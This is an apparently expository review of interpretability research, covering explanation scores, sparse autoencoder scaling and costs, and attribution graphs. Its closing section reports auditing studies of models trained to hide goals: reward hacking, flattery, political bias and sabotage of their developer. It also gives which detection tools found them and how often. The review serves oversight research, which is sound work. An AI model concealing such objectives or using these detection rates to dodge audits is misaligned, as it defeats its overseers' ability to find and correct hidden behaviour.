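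Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, tried to separate these questions. LIME removes words from a text, measures how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model to estimate each word's importance. They applied it to four versions of a language model with 22 to 304 million parameters. On common-sense questions, the overlap with the words people had marked as important was 0.233 for the smallest version and 0.230 for the largest, but a score meant to show whether an explanation reflects the model's real reasons rose from 0.304 to 0.391. This second score rose less on the other two datasets, and with 100 examples each, the increase may partly be chance.

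### How a score can rise without more understanding

The score in that experiment may rise with model size because larger models are more confident, even if the explanations are no better. The score measures how much the model's confidence falls after deleting the words that LIME ranked highest. Suppose a small model is 70% confident in its answer, a large one is 90% confident, and deleting the same words lowers both to 30%. The small model scores 0.4 and the large one 0.6, even though the two explanations are identical.

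Explanation scores for features can be misleading in a similar way, so experiments need a control, such as the untrained networks described earlier. Features from those networks often scored about as well as features from trained networks, and the difference was smaller in the larger models than in the smallest.

Part of the reason may be that the activity patterns of different tokens overlap less in a wider layer. Even a network with random weights gives each token its own pattern. Two random directions in a layer of d numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, where 0 means no overlap. That is about 0.044 for a layer 512 numbers wide and 0.016 for one 4,096 wide. With less overlap, a sparse autoencoder could separate the patterns more easily, and each would then be easy to describe, for example as "the word 'until'". If so, scores could improve with size even in untrained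 networks.

A fair test of size would therefore also score a copy of each model with random weights. Suppose features score 0.70 in a small model and 0.80 in a large one, while the random copies score 0.55 and 0.78. The trained model's score rises with size, but its advantage over the random copy falls from 0.15 to 0.02. Subtracting the random score can undervalue explanations of the trained model, however, because its features may be harder to describe. A good explanation of a trained network's feature for sarcasm is more of an achievement than a good explanation of a random network's feature for one word, even if both get the same score.

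Controls of this kind have changed conclusions before. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduces a method for reading a language model's predictions from its middle layers. The researchers also used it to translate parts of the weights into lists of tokens, which a language model graded for coherence. The new method got higher grades than an older one, but it also did so on random matrices, and without that control the improvement would have looked far greater than it was.

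Comparison with a random network tests whether a score depends on anything the subject model learned, but testing whether it depends on the explanation requires a different control. Chen trained one version of a scoring model with the explanation left blank, so its correct predictions had to come from the text alone. An experiment on model size would need this control too, because a larger model's features might be easier to predict without an explanation.

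These problems mainly weaken claims that scores hold steady or rise as the interpreted model gets larger. They give less reason to doubt the fall that OpenAI found, because inflated scores for larger models would have made that fall look smaller than it was.

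## Experiments that change the interpreter

Researchers can also keep the subject model fixed and change the interpreter. If a more capable interpreter explains the same parts better, the weaker one was missing something. If scores stop rising beyond some level of capability, those parts may not require a more capable interpreter. Bills and colleagues found that scores for explanations of GPT-2's neurons rose slowly as the explainer got larger, and later experiments show roughly where the gains stop.

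### Stronger explainers for the same features

Paulo and colleagues compared how well people, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet explained the features of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the median scores.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
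| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| Random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | −0.02 |

Moving from the 8B to the 70B explainer raised the fuzzing score by 0.06, but Claude did about as well as the 70B model. The researchers had not adapted their prompts to Claude, so it might have scored higher with better ones. The simulation scores and the scores for people are less certain than the rest because they cover only 100 features.

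The 8B explainer was slightly smaller than its subject, but it achieved most of the 70B model's improvement over a random explanation on fuzzing (0.19 compared with 0.25). However, a more capable model scored its explanations, and may have correctly interpreted descriptions that a weaker scorer would have misread. When the 8B model did the scoring instead, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70.

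Explaining features instead of neurons raised scores more than using a larger explainer did. With the 70B model as explainer, explanations of Gemma's neurons scored at most 0.62 on fuzzing, while those of its features scored 0.76. That gap is more than twice the gain from replacing the 8B explainer with the 70B one. An interpreter that fails with one way of dividing a network into parts may therefore succeed with another.

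### A small explainer trained for the task

Explainers can also improve without getting larger. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues generated many candidate descriptions of neurons and scored each one by how well it predicted the neuron's activity. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the best descriptions. The trained model outscored GPT-4, which is probably much larger.

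The comparison favours the small model because it was trained to write descriptions that do well on this kind of test, and some of its advantage could come from wording that suits the simulator. Even so, an explainer can apparently learn to describe neurons well without becoming more capable in general. How capable an interpreter must be for a task then depends on how much it has been trained for that task.

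### Explaining a feature without example texts

Li and colleagues trained explainers that never see the texts on which a feature is active. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, whose internal state at each token is a list of 4,096 numbers. A feature's direction is a list of the same length, as is the list into which a language model converts each token of a prompt before its first layer. They put the feature's numbers in place of one token in a question such as "What does this mean at layer 12?" and trained the explainer to answer with a description.

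This is straightforward when the explainer is a copy of the subject. Llama-3.1-70B, however, has an internal state of 8,192 numbers, and its directions mean different things from the subject's. Using it as the explainer therefore requires a projection, a table of numbers Π that converts a feature v of the smaller model into a list Πv that fits the larger one. This table has 8,192 × 4,096 entries, or about 34 million, for each layer of the subject.

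Li and colleagues tried two versions of the projection. One started with random entries and learned them while the explainer learned to describe features. For the other, they first ran both models on the same web text and adjusted Π to minimise

‖h₇₀ − Πh₈‖

where h₈ and h₇₀ are the internal states of the 8B and 70B models. This gave the larger model a rough translation before it had to explain anything.

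They tested the explainers on 1,550 features held out of training. A language model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each description with a stored label. A simulator also used the description to predict activity, as in the standard explanation score. The table's last column covers full activations, which none of the explainers had trained on. A full activation is the complete internal state at one token and usually mixes many features. All scores are out of 100.

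| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Judge | Simulator, features | Simulator, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, from a different developer | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |

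The 70B model scored lower than the 8B model on most of these measures, but probably not because of its size. A better starting projection raised its judge score by about 10 points and nearly tripled its score on full activations. The new projection made the subject's activations match the 70B model's own more closely, without changing the model's size or general knowledge.

Results from two other explainers support this reading. Qwen3-8B is about as large as the subject but did much worse on full activations. Llama-3-8B is a different model from the subject, yet it explained the subject about as well as the subject explained itself. Li and colleagues measured how similar each explainer's activations were to the subject's on the same text. The similarity was 97% for Llama-3-8B, 21% for the 70B model with the pre-trained projection, and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. With a few exceptions, explainers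 with more similar activations did better.

With the better projection, the 70B model described individual features about as usefully as the subject did, with simulator scores of 45.2 and 45.1, but its extra capability brought no further gain. On full activations it still trailed by 16 points. It even lost to a method that only finds the most similar training feature and copies its label. This suggests that the projection was losing much of the information.

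A copy of the subject is the same size as the subject, so these results count against the claim that an interpreter must be more capable than its subject, at least for features like these. They don't show how much capability the task requires, because the worst explainers also had the activations least similar to the subject's. They also don't show that a larger model would do worse at the usual task of reading example texts, which requires no projection.

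General ability did matter with another subject, Gemma-2-9B. Its base version got a judge score of 43.5 when explaining itself. A version trained further to follow instructions scored 57.1, although that training may have made its activations slightly less similar to the subject's. Llama-3.1-8B, the only explainer in this test that was smaller than the subject, scored 34.5, barely above the 32.4 from copying the most similar feature's label. Its low score could be due to its size or its different activations.

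### Where the training labels came from

The small explainers learned to describe features from labels in Neuronpedia, a public database of model features. A language model had written those labels from example texts, but Li and colleagues don't name that model in their error analysis. If it was much more capable than Llama-3.1-8B, the experiment shows only that a small explainer can learn from a stronger one, and interpreting a new subject model might still require a strong labeller.

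The trained explainer did more than imitate the labels it was trained on, though. On the simulator test, the 8B model's descriptions scored 45.1, slightly above the stored labels' 43.3. This test is not fully independent, because the simulator had also learned from Neuronpedia labels. One stored label described a feature as technical terms related to algorithms, although the feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The 8B explainer correctly described it as phrases that compare or contrast ideas. When the researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored as 0, they attributed about 44 of the scores to the stored label and only about 28 to clear explainer errors.

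A strong labeller might also need to label only a small sample. With 1,024 labelled features per layer (about 32,000 in all, or 0.8% of the training set), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final judge score and 89% of its final score on full activations. With the same number, Qwen3-8B reached only 35% and 46% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's. The first 32,000 or so labels could therefore require a more capable labeller than the millions that follow. But a sample of 0.8% may contain no examples of the rarest concepts, which a weak explainer is most likely to get wrong.

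### Whether a model is best at explaining itself

Li and colleagues attribute part of their result to privileged access, the advantage a model has in explaining itself over another model trained on the same data. They found the same pattern in two other tasks with Qwen3-8B as the subject. In one, they ran Qwen on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced part of its internal state with the state from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. Qwen's predictions about itself were exactly right 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B's predictions about Qwen. In the other task, the explainer had to predict how Qwen's answer would change if a hint were removed from the prompt, and the figures were 83% and 58%. When Llama was the subject, it was the better explainer in both tasks.

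This advantage may have little to do with observing internal activity. Without the replaced activation, Qwen3-8B still got 60% right in the first task, more than Llama got with it. A copy of the subject has the same knowledge and habits, so it can often predict the subject's answer by working out its own. In the hint task, for instance, it could answer the question without the hint.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that models give for their own decisions, without any special training. A model might receive a short description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. If A₀ is their accuracy without it and A₁ their accuracy with it, the explanation's value is

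(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so it scores 30%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations were more useful in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside explainer was the stronger model. GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with outside explanations, and Gemma 3 models scored 35.0% and 33.2%. Outside explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit. Some models may have gained from seeing their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models produce no such reasoning and still had a small advantage.

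*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage in having a model interpret itself. The researchers looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. After an edit renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about themselves and about each other, and each model did as well on questions about the other as the other did on questions about itself.

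| | Li and colleagues | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the explainer receives | A feature or activation, or a question with a hint | A question and the subject's answer | A conversation and a proposed edit |
| What it has to produce | A description, or the subject's new answer | An explanation that helps others predict answers | Yes or no |
| Has the outside explainer trained on the subject? | Yes | No | Yes, on the same data as the subject |
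| Advantage of self-explanation | Large against models with different activations | 1.7 to 4.3 points | None found |

These differences could account for the conflicting results. The outside models that Mayne and colleagues tested had no training on how the subject behaves, and such training might have closed the small gap. Such training did not close the gap for Li and colleagues, but their tasks often required decoding the subject's activations or giving its exact answer, and a copy of the subject has an obvious advantage at both. The yes-or-no questions were about how an edit would affect the rate of a behaviour across many responses, which a model cannot determine by internally working out its answer to one prompt. This explanation is a guess, since no single experiment varied all these conditions.

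If privileged access is real, a copy of the subject is a good interpreter, and a copy is always as large as the subject. But self-explanations can be badly wrong. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Among the models with a reported rate, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

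An investigator that runs experiments doesn't have to trust the model's account of its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B investigate its own behaviour by testing edits. The measured results are valid however capable the investigator is, although a stronger one may think of better edits to try. After training on these results, the model predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did without such training. Qwen3-8B also predicted its own behaviour nearly as well as Opus did, but its training data came from investigations that Opus had run.

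### Why better explainers stop scoring higher

Scores that level off could mean the capability threshold is low, so a 70-billion-parameter explainer is already good enough. They could also mean most of the tested parts are easy. Suppose all explainers score 0.77 on 95 out of 100 features. On the other five, a weak explainer scores 0.50 and a strong one 0.80. Their averages are about 0.76 and 0.77, and their medians are the same, even though the weak explainer fails on all five hard features.

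Paulo and colleagues report 25th-percentile scores as well as medians. On fuzzing, the 25th percentile was 0.60 for the 8B explainer, 0.67 for the 70B one and 0.68 for Claude; on detection, it was 0.59, 0.63 and 0.65. The gains level off here too, so the plateau is not confined to the easiest features. A few features in a thousand that only a very capable explainer could describe would still not show up in these figures.

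The simulation scores suggest that some tasks have more room for improvement. People's explanations scored 0.36 and Claude's 0.30, so the models had levelled off below what was possible, at least on those 100 features. A stronger scorer also made more difference on simulation, the harder task. Claude and the 70B model did equally well as scorers on fuzzing, but on simulation Claude scored 0.33 and the 70B model 0.29.

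The test material also leaves out some of the harder features. The explainers received passages of only 32 tokens, which is enough to recognise a feature for city names but not one that tracks whether a character's story contradicts something from ten pages earlier. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to miss features that depend on longer passages, and noted that longer passages would mean either showing fewer examples or using a much more powerful explainer. This is a reason to expect a higher threshold for some features.

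They also expected that features could become harder to describe by their inputs as subjects become more capable, since the explainer has to approximate all the computation that leads up to the feature. The feature's effect on the output might still be simple. To describe such effects, they used Llama 3.1 8B as both explainer and scorer, with the slightly larger Gemma 2 9B as the subject. The explainer saw which next tokens became more likely when they strengthened a feature. The 8B model could describe the effects of many features that had poor input-based explanations. A weaker interpreter can therefore sometimes succeed by describing what a feature does, although that description won't reveal what triggers the feature.

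Explaining how a model's parts connect is harder than describing each part. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools for reading the activations of Gemma-3-27B, one of which listed the active features with their descriptions. None of the tools improved Opus's predictions of which edits would change Gemma's behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Opus scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not benefit either. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but hardly ever how one led to the other. For the tool that describes activations in free text, a judge found an explicit statement of the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

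Without tools, the three predicting models scored between 0.793 and 0.819, so these questions did little to distinguish between leading models. The test may have caused another plateau here, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. The researchers also removed cases with several possible causes or unstable behaviour, which made the remaining questions cleaner than many an interpreter would face in practice.

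The explainers known to be smaller than their subjects were only slightly smaller. Llama 3.1 8B explained Gemma 2 9B fairly well from example texts and badly from activations alone, but it has only about a billion fewer parameters, so these results don't show what happens when the subject is ten or a hundred times larger than the explainer.

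## How the number of parts and connections grows

Even if every part of a larger model is as easy to explain as the parts of a small one, someone still has to find the parts, describe them and work out how they connect. The main published measurements of how this work grows come from sparse autoencoders that OpenAI and Anthropic trained in 2024. Those autoencoders and the models they were trained on are now outdated, but the trends are still relevant to the total work required.

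### Dictionary size and error

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on the internal state at a layer five sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. Their autoencoder keeps the k most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero. They trained the largest dictionary, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens.

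They measured how badly each dictionary rebuilt the layer's activity. An error of 0 means a perfect copy, and 1 means the copy is no better than always guessing the average activity. Let C be the compute used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute used to train GPT-4. The lowest error they could reach followed

L = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

| Compute for the dictionary, relative to training GPT-4 | Error from the formula |
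|---|---|
| One billionth | 0.41 |
| One ten-millionth | 0.31 |
| One hundred-thousandth | 0.24 |
| One thousandth | 0.19 |
| The same | 0.15 |

The experiments covered roughly the first three rows, so the last two are extrapolations. The exponent is so small that halving the part of the error above 0.09 takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

Each feature also takes more computation to find as the number of features grows. For GPT-4, the text needed to finish training a dictionary of n features grew roughly as n^0.65. The computation per token grows in proportion to n, so the total grows roughly as n^1.65. Finding ten times as many features therefore takes about 45 times as much computation, or 4.5 times as much per feature. Gao and colleagues expect the 0.65 exponent to rise eventually, because otherwise very large dictionaries would have almost no text per feature to learn from. If the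 text has to grow in proportion to n, finding ten times as many features takes 100 times as much computation.

None of this requires a more capable interpreter, because training an autoencoder doesn't require understanding the features it finds. But it means the total work per part can rise even when describing each part takes the same effort.

### Larger subjects need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues also varied the subject. They used a series of models with GPT-4's design, the smallest of which took roughly a millionth of GPT-4's training compute. With k fixed at 32, larger subjects needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and the error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. The second finding could matter more than the first. If error falls as n^−0.2, halving it takes 32 times as many features, but if it falls as n^−0.1, halving it takes 1,024 times as many. (These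 exponents are only for illustration.)

This is fairly direct evidence that larger models have more parts to explain, but fixing k may exaggerate the effect. A larger model may recognise 60 relevant properties of a sentence where a smaller one recognises 20, and a limit of 32 would then restrict only the larger model. A second formula, which Gao and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for GPT-4, implies that even a dictionary of unlimited size would leave an error of about 0.20 with 32 active features and 0.16 with 512. Raising the limit from 32 to 512 therefore reduces the error, but it gives an interpreter 16 times as many descriptions to read at every token.

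### How rare a concept can be

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. Many of the dictionaries' features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
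| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

A dictionary's stated size is therefore a poor guide to how many parts it contains. Only 7% of the features in OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary were dead, so it had more live features than Anthropic's largest dictionary, which was twice its size. Some features counted as dead could also be useful, because a feature for something that occurs once in 100 million tokens would probably not appear in the sample.

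Anthropic's researchers then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features. Whether a concept had one depended mostly on how often its word appeared in text. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a dictionary with n live features had an even chance of containing a concept that appeared slightly less than once in n tokens. For the largest dictionary, that is about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features, 83 times as many. If training compute grows as dictionary size raised to a power between 1.65 and 2, that dictionary would take about 1,500 to 7,000 times as much to train.

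Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. The reconstruction may still have captured the others, because several features together can identify something that has no feature of its own. For example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. A useful dictionary may therefore need fewer features than there are concepts, but its user has to read them in combination.

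The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They estimated that finding all of them, in all layers, would take much more compute than training the model, which they called untenable without more efficient methods. This estimate covers only building the dictionary, not describing the features in it.

How much of the work can be avoided depends on whether rare concepts matter. Researchers can ignore most of them when explaining typical answers, but not when looking for a hidden behaviour that one unusual phrase triggers.

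Rare features also require more text to explain. When Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens, about 10% of the features in a 16,000-feature dictionary were active fewer than 200 times, compared with 30% in a 131,000-feature dictionary. If an explainer needs 40 examples of a feature that is active once in a billion tokens, finding them takes about 40 billion tokens of text, although the same text can be searched for examples of every other feature.

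### The activity that dictionaries miss

Each of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. This remainder shrinks as dictionaries grow, but under OpenAI's formula it levels off at a floor of 0.09. Gao and colleagues suggest that some of the activity may be noise, or may have a structure that a sparse list of features cannot capture. There may be nothing to explain if it is noise, but if it has another structure, a different method might capture it where a larger dictionary of the same kind would not. The floor is uncertain because the experiments stopped well above it.

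The small part of a model's activity that a dictionary fails to capture can still matter a lot for behaviour. When Gao and colleagues replaced a layer's activity in GPT-4 with the copy made by their 16-million-feature dictionary, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

The same dictionary scored 98.2% on a measure that other researchers had used. That measure compares the damage done by the copy with the damage done by setting the whole layer to zero, which ruins the model. If GPT-4's average prediction error were 2 normally, 12 with the layer set to zero and 2.18 with the copy, the dictionary would recover 98.2% of the difference, even though an increase from 2 to 2.18 could undo the benefit of a lot of training.

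Activity that a dictionary does rebuild may also remain unexplained. Gao and colleagues write that many of the feature activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single clear meaning. On the much smaller GPT-2, they tried a test that covers both problems. They described each feature as a set of short word patterns, used the patterns to predict the feature's activity, and ran the model on those predictions. Dictionaries with more features, and fewer of them active at once, preserved more of the model's performance. This test measures overall progress better than the average explanation score does, because anything the dictionary misses lowers the result.

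### Counting features that split

A larger dictionary can have more features without covering more of the model, because one feature can split into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. Anthropic's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Some added features did cover something new, such as a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

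Features can also multiply by combining. Ten colours and ten shapes require 20 features if the dictionary keeps colour and shape apart, but 100 if it has a feature for every coloured shape. The second dictionary represents a red square with one active feature instead of two, so training that rewards sparsity may favour it.

Some properties may form curved sets instead of separate directions. The time of day, for example, could be a circle in the network's activity, with midnight between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m. Four features are enough to rebuild every point on a circle if two can be active at once. If only one can be active, the dictionary needs many features, each covering a short stretch of the circle. With n evenly spaced features, the average error is about 3.3/n², which is about 3.3% for ten features and 0.8% for twenty.

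A common circle could then take up features that could otherwise represent rare concepts. Suppose the circle matters at one token in ten, and each of many rare concepts appears once in 10 million tokens. Until the circle has about 190 features, adding another to it reduces the total error more than adding one for a rare concept. A dictionary could therefore grow for a long time while mostly describing the same circle in finer detail. How often this happens in real models is an open question.

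This weakens any claim about effort per part that relies on a dictionary's feature count. Suppose a full account of what a model represents about San Francisco takes 11 minutes to write. The effort per part is 11 minutes if the dictionary has one feature for San Francisco and one minute if it has eleven, although the model and the total effort are the same. Researchers could make the effort per part look constant, or even look like it falls, by training larger dictionaries on larger models. If they kept the dictionary the same size, each feature might have to cover more, and the parts of larger models would look harder to interpret.

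Splitting can also hide poor explanations. As explained earlier, the standard test rarely catches descriptions that are too broad, and Gao and colleagues write that this failure gets worse as features become more specific. Scores may therefore hold steady across dictionary sizes even when descriptions have become too broad.

### From features to connections

A dictionary lists a model's parts, but explaining how they work together requires knowing how they affect each other. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a simple example, in which John says he wants to be alone and Claude 3 Sonnet has to complete a sentence about how he feels. Two features contributed most to the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". One is active when someone wants time alone, and the other responds to sadness and grief.

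The researchers measured such effects in two ways. Ablation sets one feature to zero at one token and runs the model again to see how the answer changes. With 300 active features at each of 50 tokens, which is slightly more than these dictionaries averaged, that takes 15,000 runs. Attribution estimates the same effects from the gradient, which describes how the answer would respond to a small change in the layer's activity:

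attribution = feature's activation × (gradient · feature's direction)

One gradient estimates the effect of every feature at once. In the case studies in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, these estimates had a correlation of 0.8 with ablation results. An interpreter can therefore screen thousands of features with little compute and run ablations only on the most promising ones.

Anthropic's researchers developed this approach further in 2025 with attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to one output. The nodes of a graph are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on it, and the possible next tokens. A link shows how much one node directly contributes to another, with the model's attention held fixed. Activity that the features don't reconstruct appears as error nodes, where the trace stops.

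With 300 active features at each of 50 tokens, these graphs have about 115 million possible links between two layers, even though information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The number of pairs of layers also grows with depth, from 496 in a model with 32 layers to 3,160 in one with 80. Researchers therefore remove the nodes and links that contribute least to the output.

The graph for one prompt does not have to grow with the dictionary. If two layers have 12 million live features each, there are 144 trillion possible pairs between them, but the graph includes only the features active on that prompt. If a larger dictionary keeps the same number of features active, the graph has about as many nodes as before. Explaining one answer can therefore stay manageable even when mapping every connection in the model becomes impractical.

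Even so, people found the pruned graphs hard to read. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts its researchers had tried, and that understanding a graph took a few hours even for a prompt only tens of words long. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours and yield about 250 satisfying accounts. These figures show that composition takes a lot of time, but finding out whether it becomes harder with model size would require the same measurements on several models.

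A network's connections may also be difficult to count. Anthropic's researchers believe that many features in large models are spread across several layers, and they suspect that this gets worse with scale. An interpreter that studies each layer separately could count one such feature several times and then have to explain the links between the copies. They expect a similar problem in attention, where many features may share the same components.

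Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems by splitting the model's weights instead of its activity. It writes the weights W as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ

and looks for components that are simple and of which the network needs only a few on any one input. A component can include weights from several layers, so a mechanism that spans layers can count as one part. Since the components have to add up to the original weights, the method also can't quietly leave out part of the network. But the first demonstrations, in 2025, used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. They do not show how the number of components, m, grows in a large language model.

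### What explaining one model would cost

Li and colleagues used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, or about 4.2 million features in all. Meta reported using about 1.46 million GPU hours to train the model, which would cost about $2.9 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

Describing all 4.2 million features would cost $840 at the price mentioned earlier, $200 per million. That price may be too low. The 40 examples shown to the explainer for each feature contain 1,280 tokens, which would cost about $435 per million features at the token prices implied by Paulo and colleagues' estimates for scoring. Doubling the price would make little difference to the total, because scoring the descriptions costs far more than writing them. The scoring costs below assume 100 test passages per feature.

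| Step | Cost for 4.2 million features | Relative to training the model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe each feature | $840 | 0.03% |
| Score by fuzzing, with Llama 70B | $28,000 | 1% |
| Score by simulation, all tokens at once, with Llama 70B | $151,000 | 5% |
| Score by simulation, one token at a time, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $9.2 million | 315% |

Describing and fuzzing these features would therefore take little compute compared with training the model, while the strictest test would take about three times as much compute as training. Changing only the standard of evidence, with the same features and model, changes the compute needed by a factor of hundreds.

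The number of features matters just as much. With a billion live features per layer, enough for concepts that appear about once in a billion tokens, the descriptions would cost $6.4 million and fuzzing would cost $216 million, or 74 times as much as training the model. Each layer's dictionary would have about 1,000 times as many parameters as the whole model.

These prices do not include the connections. If a person's time costs $50 an hour, three hours of work on one attribution graph costs $150, enough to pay for descriptions of 750,000 features.

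## Investigations of whole models

A complete list of a model's features would not settle whether the model has a hidden goal. Researchers use auditing games to test whether investigators can answer questions like that. One team trains a model to have a particular goal or habit, and the investigators, who can be people or AI agents, try to find it without being told what it is. The first team knows the right answer, so it can score the investigators' answers.

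### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game with a model trained to conceal its objective, which was reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators detected the objective. The investigators were probably more capable than the model, since researchers in 2025 could carry out longer and more open-ended investigations than language models could.

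People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic built an AI agent to play it repeatedly. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that the agent could chat with the subject, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

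Running extra copies of the same agent tripled the success rate without making any single agent more capable. Four independent attempts would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). If Anthropic ran more than four agents, either the agents made many of the same mistakes or combining their findings lost some correct answers.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of training data were key to winning this game. But Anthropic had used the game to develop the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar one. The announcement doesn't name the model behind the agent or the model it investigated, so the result doesn't show how capable an investigator needs to be.

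Questioning alone can still find many behaviours that show up in conversation. Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the transcripts. Auditing is easier still when the model hides nothing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent investigate models, some of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company openly. The pair identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models.

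### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One hidden objective is a small sample, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests, and some give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Further training made all of them less likely to admit to the behaviour.

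The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is newer and generally more capable than its subject. It could always chat with the subject, and in most tests it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
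|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the subject continue plain text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the subject write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the subject's answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from a separate auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Shifting the subject's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

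The three best tools only question the model being investigated, and without a helper model to write the prompts they were no better than ordinary chat. Five tools that read or change the model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against admitting it. On models with the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

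The averages combine very different results for different behaviours. In one group of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, chat alone exposed the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, and a tool that describes internal activity in words raised it to 14. Both internal tools clearly helped, but two of the questioning tools reached 15. For the models that praised only Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped, but having the subject write the user's messages revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

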